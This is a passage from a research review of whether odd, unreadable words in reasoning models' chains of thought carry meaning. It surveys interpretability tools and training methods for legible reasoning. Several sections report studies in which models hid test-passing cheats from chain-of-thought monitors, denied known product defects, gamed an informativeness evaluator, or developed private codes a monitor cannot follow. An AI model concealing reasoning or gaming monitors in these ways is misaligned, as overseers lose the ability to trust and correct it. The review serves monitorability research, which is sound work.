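Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a good objection to the hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that the tests confuse an unfaithful text with an incomplete one. No short account can include everything that influenced an answer, so an omission alone doesn't show that the text is unfaithful. Many chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and the hint appeared much more often when models had a larger budget for reasoning, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint could act through the chain of thought by changing what the model wrote there, so the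 text can affect the answer without naming the hint.

This seems right about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the reader much. An account with a harmful omission, such as a leaked answer key, reads just as well as one with a harmless omission, such as the weather.

Even the count of how often models mention a hint depends on the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automated methods to grade the same kinds of response. When the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, an automated pipeline counted 97.3% of the responses as faithful, while Claude Sonnet counted 53.9%. For hints that involved breaking rules, the figures were closer, at 88.4% and 79.4%. If judges disagree this much about whether plain English acknowledges a hint, their readings of the phrase "disclaim illusions" deserve little weight.

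### How much unreadability shows

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers should not treat a chain of thought as sufficient for understanding a model unless they have checked it in some other way. The evidence from readers supports this view. People and judges can follow a text without knowing which steps mattered, and the text can leave out the reason for the answer.

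The opposite inference, from "nobody can read it" to "it means nothing", is also weak, because readers can miss meaning that is there. GPT-4o gave poor marks to followable chemistry and probably to coherent Chinese, and people failed to follow some ordinary English. Those texts at least used words in their public senses, whereas someone who first comes across "aggregator" in o3's reasoning can't rely on the word's public sense.

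Unreadability also doesn't help much in choosing between the possible explanations of o3's odd passages. People picked out these passages because they couldn't read them, and we would expect them to be unreadable whether the words had an unfamiliar meaning, only provided room for computation, or were debris. Unreadability is some evidence of noise when a passage is compared with the rest of a chain. Most of what these models write is readable, so a passage that no reader can understand is more likely to be noise than one picked at random. R1's token soup did turn out to be noise, but confirming this required a different server.

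Researchers could learn more from readers by asking them to predict what a model does next, as well as to interpret its text. Someone with access to o3's reasoning could show people a few hundred passages that end at the word "vantage", along with what o3 did next in each. The readers would then guess the next step in new passages, some of which would have a blank in place of "vantage". If they guessed better with the word than with the blank, the word would carry information that the surrounding text didn't, even if no reader could say what it meant.

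## Evidence from the model's internal states

Someone with a model's weights can record the activations at an odd word and change them while the model runs. People who try to guess what o3 does after "vantage" have only the text. For "brindle", the invented word that a model tends to write before checking a line, a researcher could find out whether the activations represent the same thing each time, such as doubt about the last line, and whether later passes use them. If they represent doubt, the researcher could then remove that representation, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the model skips the check.

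### Tools for looking inside

At each token, every layer of the network adds its results to the numbers in a shared list. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this list has 3,584 entries. Researchers have several ways to work out what the list represents.

The simplest method is the logit lens. A model's last step turns the final layer's list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to the list from a middle layer, which shows which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there. If a model were about to write "They can inspect vantage of conversation", the lens might show "view" in the middle layers and "vantage" only near the top, which would be a good hint that "vantage" means something like "view".

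A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one fact from a model's activations, such as whether the previous line contains an error. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it.

With sparse features, nobody has to choose in advance which fact to look for. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. People or models then label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. If the model uses "brindle" in an odd way, a label such as "occurs at brindle" wouldn't help explain the word. The pattern would be much more informative if it were also strong where the model writes "that can't be right" in plain English.

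Attribution traces which features contributed to later features and to the answer, and patching tests the result by replacing some activations with others. In a 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed a feature for Texas contributing to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had traced the features in a substitute network that imitates Claude but has more readable parts, so the trace could have been wrong about Claude itself. The interpretation is much more convincing because the "Sacramento" answer came from Claude rather than the substitute.

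### An addition done one way and explained another

The same study looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

Claude gave this explanation after answering, so it isn't direct evidence about chains of thought. Another example from the study is closer to direct evidence. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude sometimes starts with a target number for a calculation and then finds steps that lead to it.

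A mismatch between a word and the activations behind it doesn't show that the word has changed its meaning. In the addition case, "carrying the 1" had its ordinary meaning in Claude's explanation, and the explanation was false. Suppose the activations at "brindle" represent doubt only half the times the model writes it. Perhaps "brindle" means doubt and the model often misuses it, or perhaps it means something else that often accompanies doubt. As with Davidson's yawl, more evidence can help to decide. If the model goes on to check the line even when the activations before the word didn't represent doubt, the model's later passes are processing "brindle" as a sign of doubt, and the uses without doubt look like mistakes.

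### Reading a cipher from the inside

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained an open 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to reason in ROT-13 but answer in English. ROT-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Fang and Marks then tried to decode the reasoning without using their knowledge of the cipher.

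Their 50 test questions each needed two intermediate steps. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The decoding worked as follows:

1. Record the activations at every token of the encoded reasoning.
2. Apply the logit lens at layer 58 and note the most likely token each time.
3. Drop repeated words and any tokens that the lens shows with low confidence.
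4. Tell a small language model that the result is a corrupted transcript, and ask it to reconstruct the original paragraph.

For a question about the president in 1905, the third step produced "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The wording is rough but understandable. The same method at layer 40 produced mostly fragments.

To measure success, a larger model compared each reconstructed paragraph with the true English version on a scale from 0 to 10. Fang and Marks report substantial accuracy on this scale, with a clear improvement from dropping the low-confidence tokens. Averaging over several layers hardly helped. The scores measure overall similarity, so they don't show what share of the individual statements came through correctly. (The model's own answers were right 72% of the time, which is a separate matter.)

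Some of the reconstructed statements were wrong. For a question about the secretary of state in 2009, the model's reasoning named Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, but the reconstructed paragraph began with Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush. Bush appears in neither the original reasoning nor the lens output, so the small model must have added him. However, the lens output contains the fragment "Cond" several times, and Rice held the post until January 2009, so the reasoning model may have considered her without writing her name. If so, the lens recovered something missing from the text, which the grader would have counted as an error.

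This is the best demonstration so far that people can recover unreadable reasoning from activations, but Fang and Marks made their training data by putting ordinary reasoning through the cipher, so every encoded passage had a plain English original. Nobody would have that advantage with o3, whose phrase "vantage illusions parted" may have no English original. Fang and Marks also point out that such light training may have left the model's English-like activations in place, and that an encoding that arose during reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly.

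The fourth step could then mislead, because the small model's instructions imply that a sensible paragraph exists, and it would probably write one even from meaningless tokens. There would also be no original to compare the paragraph with. A test on o3-like text would therefore need a control that runs the same steps on deliberately scrambled reasoning. If the control paragraphs were just as fluent, fluency would not be evidence that the decoding works.

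A technique from the paper's appendix may work better for odd words. Fang and Marks recorded the activations at the end of the words "Sally Ride", subtracted those for random words, and used the difference as a probe. It responded most strongly where the encoded text was about her. Researchers could use a probe like this to test a proposed meaning, but not to find one.

### Systems that describe activations in sentences

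The logit lens produces only single tokens. Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) introduced models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. These models learn from cases with known answers, and they matched or beat earlier methods on model-auditing tests.

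Questions suggest answers, so an oracle asked whether the model doubted its last line may just give a plausible reply. Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to get past electronic locks, invented a reason involving memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes the problem to part of the original training data, and proposes training on better conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and tokens at once.

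The Anthropic team preferred a system that needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single list of activations and writes a few short snippets about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the snippets and tries to rebuild the list. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt list is close to the original. The researchers report

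fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt lists) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a good deal of what is in the activations survives being put into English.

Editing the descriptions also changed what the model did. Before Claude Opus 4.6 finished a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's description of its activations mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended with the new rhyme. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though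 the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

But the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by another method.

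#### Why a good reconstruction can still mislead

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a description can be inaccurate even when another model can rebuild the activations from it. Suppose the verbaliser writes "Texas" whenever it should write "France", and vice versa, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstructions are as good as before, but a person who reads the descriptions will think the model is working on the wrong place. As in Lewis's lanterns, the sender and receiver can use either convention, and the reward doesn't favour the one people use.

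Denamganaï also tested how much readers learn from real descriptions. Each reader had to pick the true statement about a conversation from a list that also held eight false versions, each with one or two details changed. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches the reader's result when given evidence from a different conversation, and 100% is a perfect result. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another. When it read the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100%. The test is harsh because each description covers the activations at just one token near the end. More worryingly, a probe could detect from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

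Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out a state without correctly describing what the state does. They accept that the reward experiment shows a causal connection to the answer, but doubt that it shows a belief about the reward. The model might just be responding to the content of the edit, as it would to a prompt that said even numbers carry a penalty.

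The descriptions are more than guesswork, though these criticisms are good reasons not to take single sentences literally. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B was asked to name hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all of the 32 wordings of the request.

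The activations at a word like "vantage" also represent the surrounding text, so a description of them might be about the chemistry problem and not about anything "vantage" contributes. Researchers should compare it with descriptions of ordinary words in similar places. We should also expect the verbaliser to produce fluent English even if the content of an odd word has no good English equivalent, because it begins by imitating summaries that Claude wrote and its training discourages it from moving far from that style.

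#### Unreadable text that did carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues briefly mention that in early experiments, where the verbaliser hadn't first learned to imitate readable summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

This may be the clearest example so far of how unreadable text can have content. One network wrote text that made no sense to people, and another recovered more and more information from it. The reward depended only on how well the second network rebuilt the activations. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, this text could easily count as representing the activations, because training kept it for helping to rebuild them.

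The odd words in o3's reasoning may not be similar, because the garbled text was the reconstructor's only source of information. In a chain of thought, later passes can also use the question, the plain English around an odd word, and the activations at earlier tokens, so there is much less pressure on any one word to carry information.

### Two theories of translation without a dictionary

Building a bilingual dictionary requires examples of the same message in both languages, and nobody has those for a model's unintelligible reasoning text. Two papers address how translation could work without such examples, though neither is about chains of thought.

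Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied agents that sent each other lists of numbers while playing cooperative games. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross the same junction. The researchers count two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

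P(situation | message) ∝ P(message | situation) × P(situation)

Suppose 20% of a model's lines contain a mistake, and the model writes "brindle" after 60% of the mistaken lines and 5% of the correct ones. After "brindle", the chance of a mistake is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%

Suppose people working on the same problems write "not sure about that" after 45% of mistaken lines and 4% of correct ones. By the same calculation, a line followed by that phrase has a 74% chance of being mistaken, so the phrase is an excellent translation of "brindle", even though people use it less often than the model uses "brindle". If people write "wait" after 80% of mistaken lines and 40% of correct ones, a line followed by "wait" has only a 33% chance of being mistaken, so "wait" would be a poor translation.

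Andreas and colleagues considered matching messages by what the listener does instead, but this can require a false translation. In their example, a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a shape. The speaker has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's language has only "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many". The hexagon is large, but "many" also covers a small shape, so only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, although it is false of a hexagon. Someone who wants to understand a model's reasoning needs the true translation, "many". Using the true translation usually reduces the listener's reward only slightly in practice. Andreas and colleagues prove that if the beliefs the two messages lead a listener to hold differ by at most *D* on average, a rational listener's expected reward falls by no more than √(2*D*), where rewards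 run from 0 to 1.

The method assumes that people and agents play the same game, that researchers know how often each of them sends each message in each situation, and that the possible situations are known. Reasoning text partly meets the first assumption, since people also write notes while they solve mathematics problems. For the second, researchers can estimate how often an open model uses a word. The third is the weakest, because researchers can list a car's possible positions on a map but not everything "vantage" might be about. Some of its meaning may concern the model's own computation, for which people have no corresponding notes. If the right meaning isn't on the list, the method will return the closest one that is, which will be wrong.

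*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to translate without a shared game. The intended application is whale communication, but the paper explains the idea with Welsh. Suppose we know that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring, and we find three Welsh sentences about the same facts. *Siarc* is the only word that occurs twice in one sentence, so it probably means "shark". *Eog* appears in a sentence with *siarc*, so it is probably "salmon", which leaves *bennog* for "herring". In general, the method compares every translator in some large family and picks the one whose translations are most plausible taken together.

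In one of their models of language, the facts form a network, and the error of the chosen translator is at most proportional to

log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of sentences, *n* and *r* are the numbers of things that can be described in the known and the unknown language, *d* is the number of facts connecting each thing to others, and *α* measures how far the facts expressed in the two languages agree. More text shrinks only the second term. The first depends on *d* and *α*, and it quadruples if *α* halves.

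o3's reasoning does fairly well on common ground, because a model and a mathematician agree about algebra, and most of the words around "vantage" are ordinary English. It does worse on connections. A word that appears in many different statements gives a translator plenty to work with, but "disclaim disclaim illusions" gives almost nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also mainly analyse lossless translation, in which different texts always have different translations. If "makes illusions" is sometimes just a verbal tic, a good translation should drop it, and that assumption fails.

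The method's most important assumption is that a correct translator exists and is among those it considers. For o3's odd words, that assumption is in dispute. The method will pick a best translator even for pure noise, so its output can't show that there was anything to translate. To show that, the translations would have to yield successful predictions about new problems.

A dictionary for one model's reasoning text might not work for another's. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that separate runs of outcome-based training changed the wording in different ways, even with the same starting model and data. This fits Lewis's view that the choice of signal is arbitrary. Sullivan and Koller also prove that such training permits unlimited drift from human language, and that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure of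 drift can also be high for readable text. A model that almost always wrote the same clear English proof would score as having drifted enormously, because it would give almost no probability to the many other things people might write.

### How to settle the question for one word

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full study of an odd word, though it concerns words that the researchers redefined on purpose. They gave the open model QwQ-32B puzzles about stacking blocks, but replaced the terms with unrelated words. "Pick up" became "attack", for example, and the prompt included the rules for each action. QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary terms and 35% of those with the replacements.

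As QwQ reasoned, its activations for "attack" grew more similar to its activations for the words that stood for "pick up" in other versions of the puzzle. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then averaged the activations for each action over many versions, which should cancel out the words' original meanings. Inserting these averages early in the reasoning raised accuracy. Replacing the activations for each action with the matching average also worked better than replacing them with the average for a different action.

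So an ordinary English word can take on a new meaning inside a model, and researchers can find that meaning in the activations and show that it affects the model's accuracy. But removing the new meanings lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than a comparable disruption did. In early layers, even random changes helped, perhaps because they weakened the old meanings. The researchers also already knew what "attack" meant, because they had defined it.

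No published study seems to have done the same for an odd word that arose in training. Suppose an open model did pick up the habit of writing "brindle". A study could go like this:

1. Collect a few thousand uses of the word on problems that the model can't solve without reasoning. Analyse any repetitive loops separately, and set half of the uses aside.
2. Use the logit lens, sparse features and a verbaliser on the first half to propose a meaning, such as "the last line may be wrong".
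3. Train a probe for that meaning only on passages of plain English that don't contain "brindle". See whether it responds at "brindle" more than at other words in similar places.
4. Prevent later tokens from reading the activations at "brindle", and measure how often the model checks its work. Do the same with a neighbouring word for comparison.
5. Leave the text unchanged, but replace the activations at "brindle" with those from "sallow", the word that usually comes before a new line of reasoning.
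6. Change only the part of the activations that represents doubt, and predict what the model will do on the uses set aside.

Unlike exchanging the words in the text, the fifth step can test whether the activations at a word's position carry the difference between two words. They do if the text still contains "brindle" but the model behaves as if it had written "sallow". The step would also work for the gaps GPT-5 habitually leaves between quotation marks, where the text is the same each time.

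Even a meaningless token can affect a model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some filler tokens help a model more than others, and that which ones help varies by model. If the model solves fewer problems after "sallow" replaces "brindle", "brindle" might just be better filler. The study should therefore predict a specific effect, such as whether the model goes back to the doubtful line, rather than only a change in accuracy.

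| Explanation of "brindle" | Does the probe for doubt respond at the word? | What happens if later tokens can't read it? | What happens if the doubt is removed there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It means doubt, and later steps use it | Yes, across many kinds of problem | The model checks less often | The model stops going back to the doubtful line |
| It reports doubt, but later steps don't use it | Yes | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
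| It only provides room for computation | No more than at other words | Accuracy falls on some problems | No more than after a random change of the same size |
| It is a spandrel or other debris | No more than at other words | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

If the probe doesn't respond, the proposed meaning may be wrong, and the researchers would have to test others before concluding that the word has none. Failing to find any meaning would be weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The table covers only pure cases. A word that began as debris and later became useful might show a weak version of the first pattern, and only in some kinds of problem.

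A proposed translation might still be wrong in its details. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to test one. The researchers taught models new words without changing the rest of the network, asked the models to define them, and put each definition into a prompt to see whether it had the same effect as the word. Some definitions included words that people saw as unrelated but that worked on the model. A translation can therefore work for the model and still be useless to a reader, so people should also check whether it helps them predict the model's next step.

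If the developer had saved copies of the model from different stages of training, researchers could track how the word changed. They might not need a new verbaliser for every copy. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verbaliser can be reused on lightly retrained versions of its model, and that reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model tested. Long reinforcement learning could change the activations more than light retraining does.

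Models that reason in invented symbols would be good for researchers to practice interpreting. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that learned to reason in tokens with no English meaning. Training alone gave these tokens a frequency distribution resembling Zipf's law. Researchers couldn't read an English meaning into these tokens, as they can with "illusions", so any meaning they found would have to come from how the model used them.

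Outsiders can't do any of this with o3, because every tool here requires the activations or a copy of the model, and OpenAI hasn't released the weights. OpenAI could run the whole study on the word "vantage". If it has kept the checkpoints from o3's training, it could also find out when the word began to have any effect.

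## How machine reasoning could be made understandable to people

OpenAI could try to work out what "vantage" meant in o3's reasoning, or it could train its next model to write notes that people can follow. Deciphering the word would explain transcripts that o3 has already written, but a new model might never use it. Training the new model to write plainly would not make o3's transcripts any clearer. Most published work is about training, but in both cases it helps to know what people need in order to learn from an opaque text.

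### What a reader needs

Archaeologists have long worked with texts that surely mean something although nobody can read them. Palace clerks in Bronze Age Greece kept accounts in a script called Linear B. Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 without a translation of any Linear B text to work from, and found that the language was an early form of Greek. Linear A, an older script from Crete, shares many of its signs, so scholars can guess how the words sounded. They still can't read it, because much less of it survives and nobody has identified the language.

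Ventris could rely on clerks who used the same word for the same goods in one inventory after another. o3's odd words are less regular, and this makes them slower to learn. Suppose o3 changes its way of picturing a problem in 30% of its steps, but in 90% of the steps that follow a meaningful "vantage". If every "vantage" is meaningful, a reader has to notice a gap of 60 percentage points. Now suppose that only a third of them are, which is Schoen's rough estimate for o3's odd words in general, and that the rest are noise. The rate after "vantage" is then

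⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 30% = 50%

The gap has shrunk to 20 points, a third of its former size. The reader needs about nine times as many examples to detect it, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Irregular use is therefore a much smaller obstacle for OpenAI, which has millions of o3's sentences, than for outsiders with a few dozen.

Readers also need to see what the words are about. Many Linear B tablets have small pictures of the goods beside the words, followed by numbers. In a chain of thought, the problem, the readable steps and the final answer could provide similar context.

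Linear B was deciphered without paired examples in a known language, so they aren't essential, though they would have saved a great deal of time. Paired examples also help in checking a decipherment, as when Fang and Marks graded their decoded passages against the plain English originals.

Without paired examples, researchers have to test a decipherment by its predictions. Some scholars doubted Michael Ventris's decipherment of Linear B until the archaeologist Carl Blegen tried his sign values on a tablet Ventris had never seen, and so could not have fitted them to. The values produced the word for "tripod" beside a picture of a tripod, and words for vessels with three handles, four handles and no handles beside matching pictures.

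To understand a text, a reader needs to know its subject as well as its language. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians responded to the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes there that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Daniel Litt, who has that background, says it did not take him long to be convinced.

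### Learning from a machine that uses no words

Grandmasters have learned ideas from a chess program that never put them into words. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so nothing in its training linked its activations to human chess vocabulary. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that people might not have, then tried to teach these ideas to four leading grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

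The researchers found the ideas as follows:

1. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, record its activations along the continuation it prefers and along a worse one.
2. Look for a direction in the activations, **v**, that scores the preferred continuation at least as high as the worse one at every step: **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻. Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the two sets of activations. Among the directions that satisfy this, choose one that uses few of the network's numbers.
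3. Discard directions that patterns from human games can account for as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games can.
4. Train an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the idea. Keep the idea only if the copy then chooses better moves in new positions of the same kind.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for them, and tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

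The right answer was always AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure how well the players had learned to choose the same moves. With only four players, some of the gain could have come from practice or from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero usually chooses. Even so, this is good evidence that people can learn a machine's concept from examples and outcomes, without a definition. Fifty well-chosen uses of "vantage", each followed by what o3 did next, might teach people the term better than a dictionary entry would.

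Chess makes this unusually easy, though, because the grandmasters could see the whole position and already had nearly all the knowledge needed to understand it. The last step of the search also discarded every idea that another network couldn't learn from examples. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's private ideas can be taught, but not what share.

### Writing for a weaker reader

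Shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it tried training a model to write solutions that people could understand more easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, at first rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the model began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. The researchers showed solutions from different stages to contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate with the later solutions, particularly on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

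The researchers then introduced a verifier, a small model whose original training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the large one's. The training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model, called the prover, receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. A sneaky one earns the most for solutions that are incorrect and convince it anyway.
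3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions of both kinds, and the cycle repeats.

Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones might contain a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that misstated one sentence of the problem. Verifiers became harder to fool. The contractors, who had no part in the training, became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the model's solutions had been at the start, and more of them were correct.

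But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The true loss may be smaller than they measured. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with different instructions, which may be why the helpful one got worse towards the end of each round. The model also had to use the same text both to work out its answer and to explain it to a reader, which is difficult.

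The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

They define legibility by whether a reader can tell that a solution is right, whatever process produced it. A prover could therefore pass every check with a clear proof unrelated to how it found the answer. That may be enough for a mathematics problem, but a reader still wouldn't learn what role "disclaim illusions" played in the working.

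Later studies disagree about what happens when training rewards only correct answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that such training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, probably because the model settles into narrower and more predictable patterns. The gain was negligible when the training problems were too hard, and allowing longer reasoning during training could reduce it. This finding appears to conflict with the results from Kirchner's contractors, but a 45-second check by a person is a different test from monitoring, and Kirchner's team kept training until the solutions reached the length limit.

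### A reward for telling the reader something

A more recent proposal needs no verifier and no correct answers. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The model makes 16 attempts at a question. The training program takes the output of one attempt and works out how probable the model finds it after that attempt's reasoning. It then compares this with the average probability of the same output over the reasoning from all 16 attempts:

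score = log P(output | question, its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | question, reasoning) over the 16 attempts]

Suppose the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 chains. The average is (0.8 + 15 × 0.1) / 16 ≈ 0.144, and the score, in natural logarithms, is log(0.8 / 0.144) ≈ 1.7. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all 16 chains, the score is 0, because the reasoning hasn't told anyone which output to expect. An easy question to which every chain gives the same answer therefore earns almost nothing, however clearly the model explains itself. (The program also divides the score by the length of the output, so that long outputs don't earn more just for being long.)

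An earlier version of the paper by Anwar and colleagues used this score to repair models whose reasoning had already become less useful to a monitor. The training maximised

informativeness − β × (change in the model's outputs from where it started)

A larger β holds the outputs closer to those of the starting model. No part of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct or whether a monitor approves of it. The researchers tried it on three kinds of degraded model:

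| Degraded model | What had gone wrong | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to reason briefly | Median reasoning fell from 886 to 256 tokens, and coverage from 0.89 to 0.74 out of 1 | Coverage reached 0.86, with a median of 598 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for passing visible tests and for appearing honest to a monitor | It wrote code that passed only the visible tests, and its reasoning hid this | The monitor was right about 79% of the time, as before the damage, and cheating fell |
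| GPT-OSS-120B as a customer-support agent, trained on invented company documents | It denied known product defects in 75.7% of cases, and the monitor was right 72.8% of the time | It denied none, and the monitor was always right |

The compressed model is the clearest success, because its accuracy hardly changed while its reasoning regained most of what the compression had removed, although the reasoning also became longer. With a larger β, the median length was 341 tokens, but coverage reached only 0.81.

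The support agent's perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems that a monitor could read the agent's reasoning, because once the agent had stopped denying defects, a monitor that called every response honest would have been right every time. The training clearly restored the agent's honesty, but this test couldn't show how much more useful the reasoning had become for detecting dishonesty.

The training produced a changed model that wrote new text, so none of this recovered what the old reasoning had meant. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to train Qwen3-32B to say so more often when it noticed it was being tested. It mentioned being tested in 11.8% of its reasoning chains before training and in 7.2%, 23.0% or 28.1% afterwards, depending on β. Its compliance with harmful requests also fell, from 34.2% to between 5 and 12%, though nothing in the reward concerned harm. The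 researchers say they can't tell whether the training led the model to report thoughts it already had or changed the thoughts themselves. The October 2026 revision of the paper leaves out all four of these experiments.

The revision adds legibility and coverage grades for models trained in settings where they could cheat. In all three settings, legibility stayed above 3.9 out of 4, even for models whose reasoning concealed the cheating. The informativeness reward mainly improved coverage, for example from 0.97 to 2.47 out of 4 on a task of translating mathematics into a formal language. The reward has therefore worked on fluent English that left things out, but no one has tried it on text like "vantage illusions parted", where the wording itself is hard to understand.

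### A private code can also be informative

On text like that, the reward could do harm, because it measures what the reasoning tells the *model*. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with options A to D, and its reasoning consists of one odd word, with a different word for each option. On some question it picks the four options equally often. After a given word, it chooses the matching option 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Four of the 16 attempts use the same word, so the average probability of the chosen answer is

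(4 × 0.97 + 12 × 0.01) / 16 = 0.25

The score is log(0.97 / 0.25) ≈ 1.36, almost the maximum of log 4 ≈ 1.39 for four equally likely answers. But a person without the key has only a one in four chance of guessing the answer from the word. The words also contain no reasoning, only the choice of answer.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They distinguish two reasons a monitor may fail. It may be unable to tell what the reasoning will lead to, which they call the information gap, or it may predict the result correctly but misjudge whether it is a problem. A private code widens the information gap while leaving the reward high.

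They also gave small models an incentive to develop such a code, by rewarding them for solving equations while making a monitor expect them to fail. With the informativeness reward added, one of five runs drifted into text that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had the highest informativeness score but failed at the equations. The others mostly left out steps, included mistakes that they then ignored, or stopped trying to fool the monitor. Private codes therefore seem hard for small models to use well, which is somewhat reassuring but provides little evidence about larger models.

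Milder gaming of the evaluator was easier to produce. When GPT-OSS-120B was told in a prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of its reasoning chains contained the answer at least twice, up from 4%. Repeating the answer makes the text more predictable without making it more helpful.

Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring informativeness with a different model, one without the private key. This seems the right direction, and it would make the method similar to Kirchner's verifier. The outside model should probably stay fixed during training. If it were trained alongside the writer, the two could develop a shared code, as happened when Anthropic's early verbalisers wrote garbled text that their partner models could use. However, a fixed outside model has its own blind spots, and a writer under enough training pressure will learn to exploit them.

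### Translation by another model

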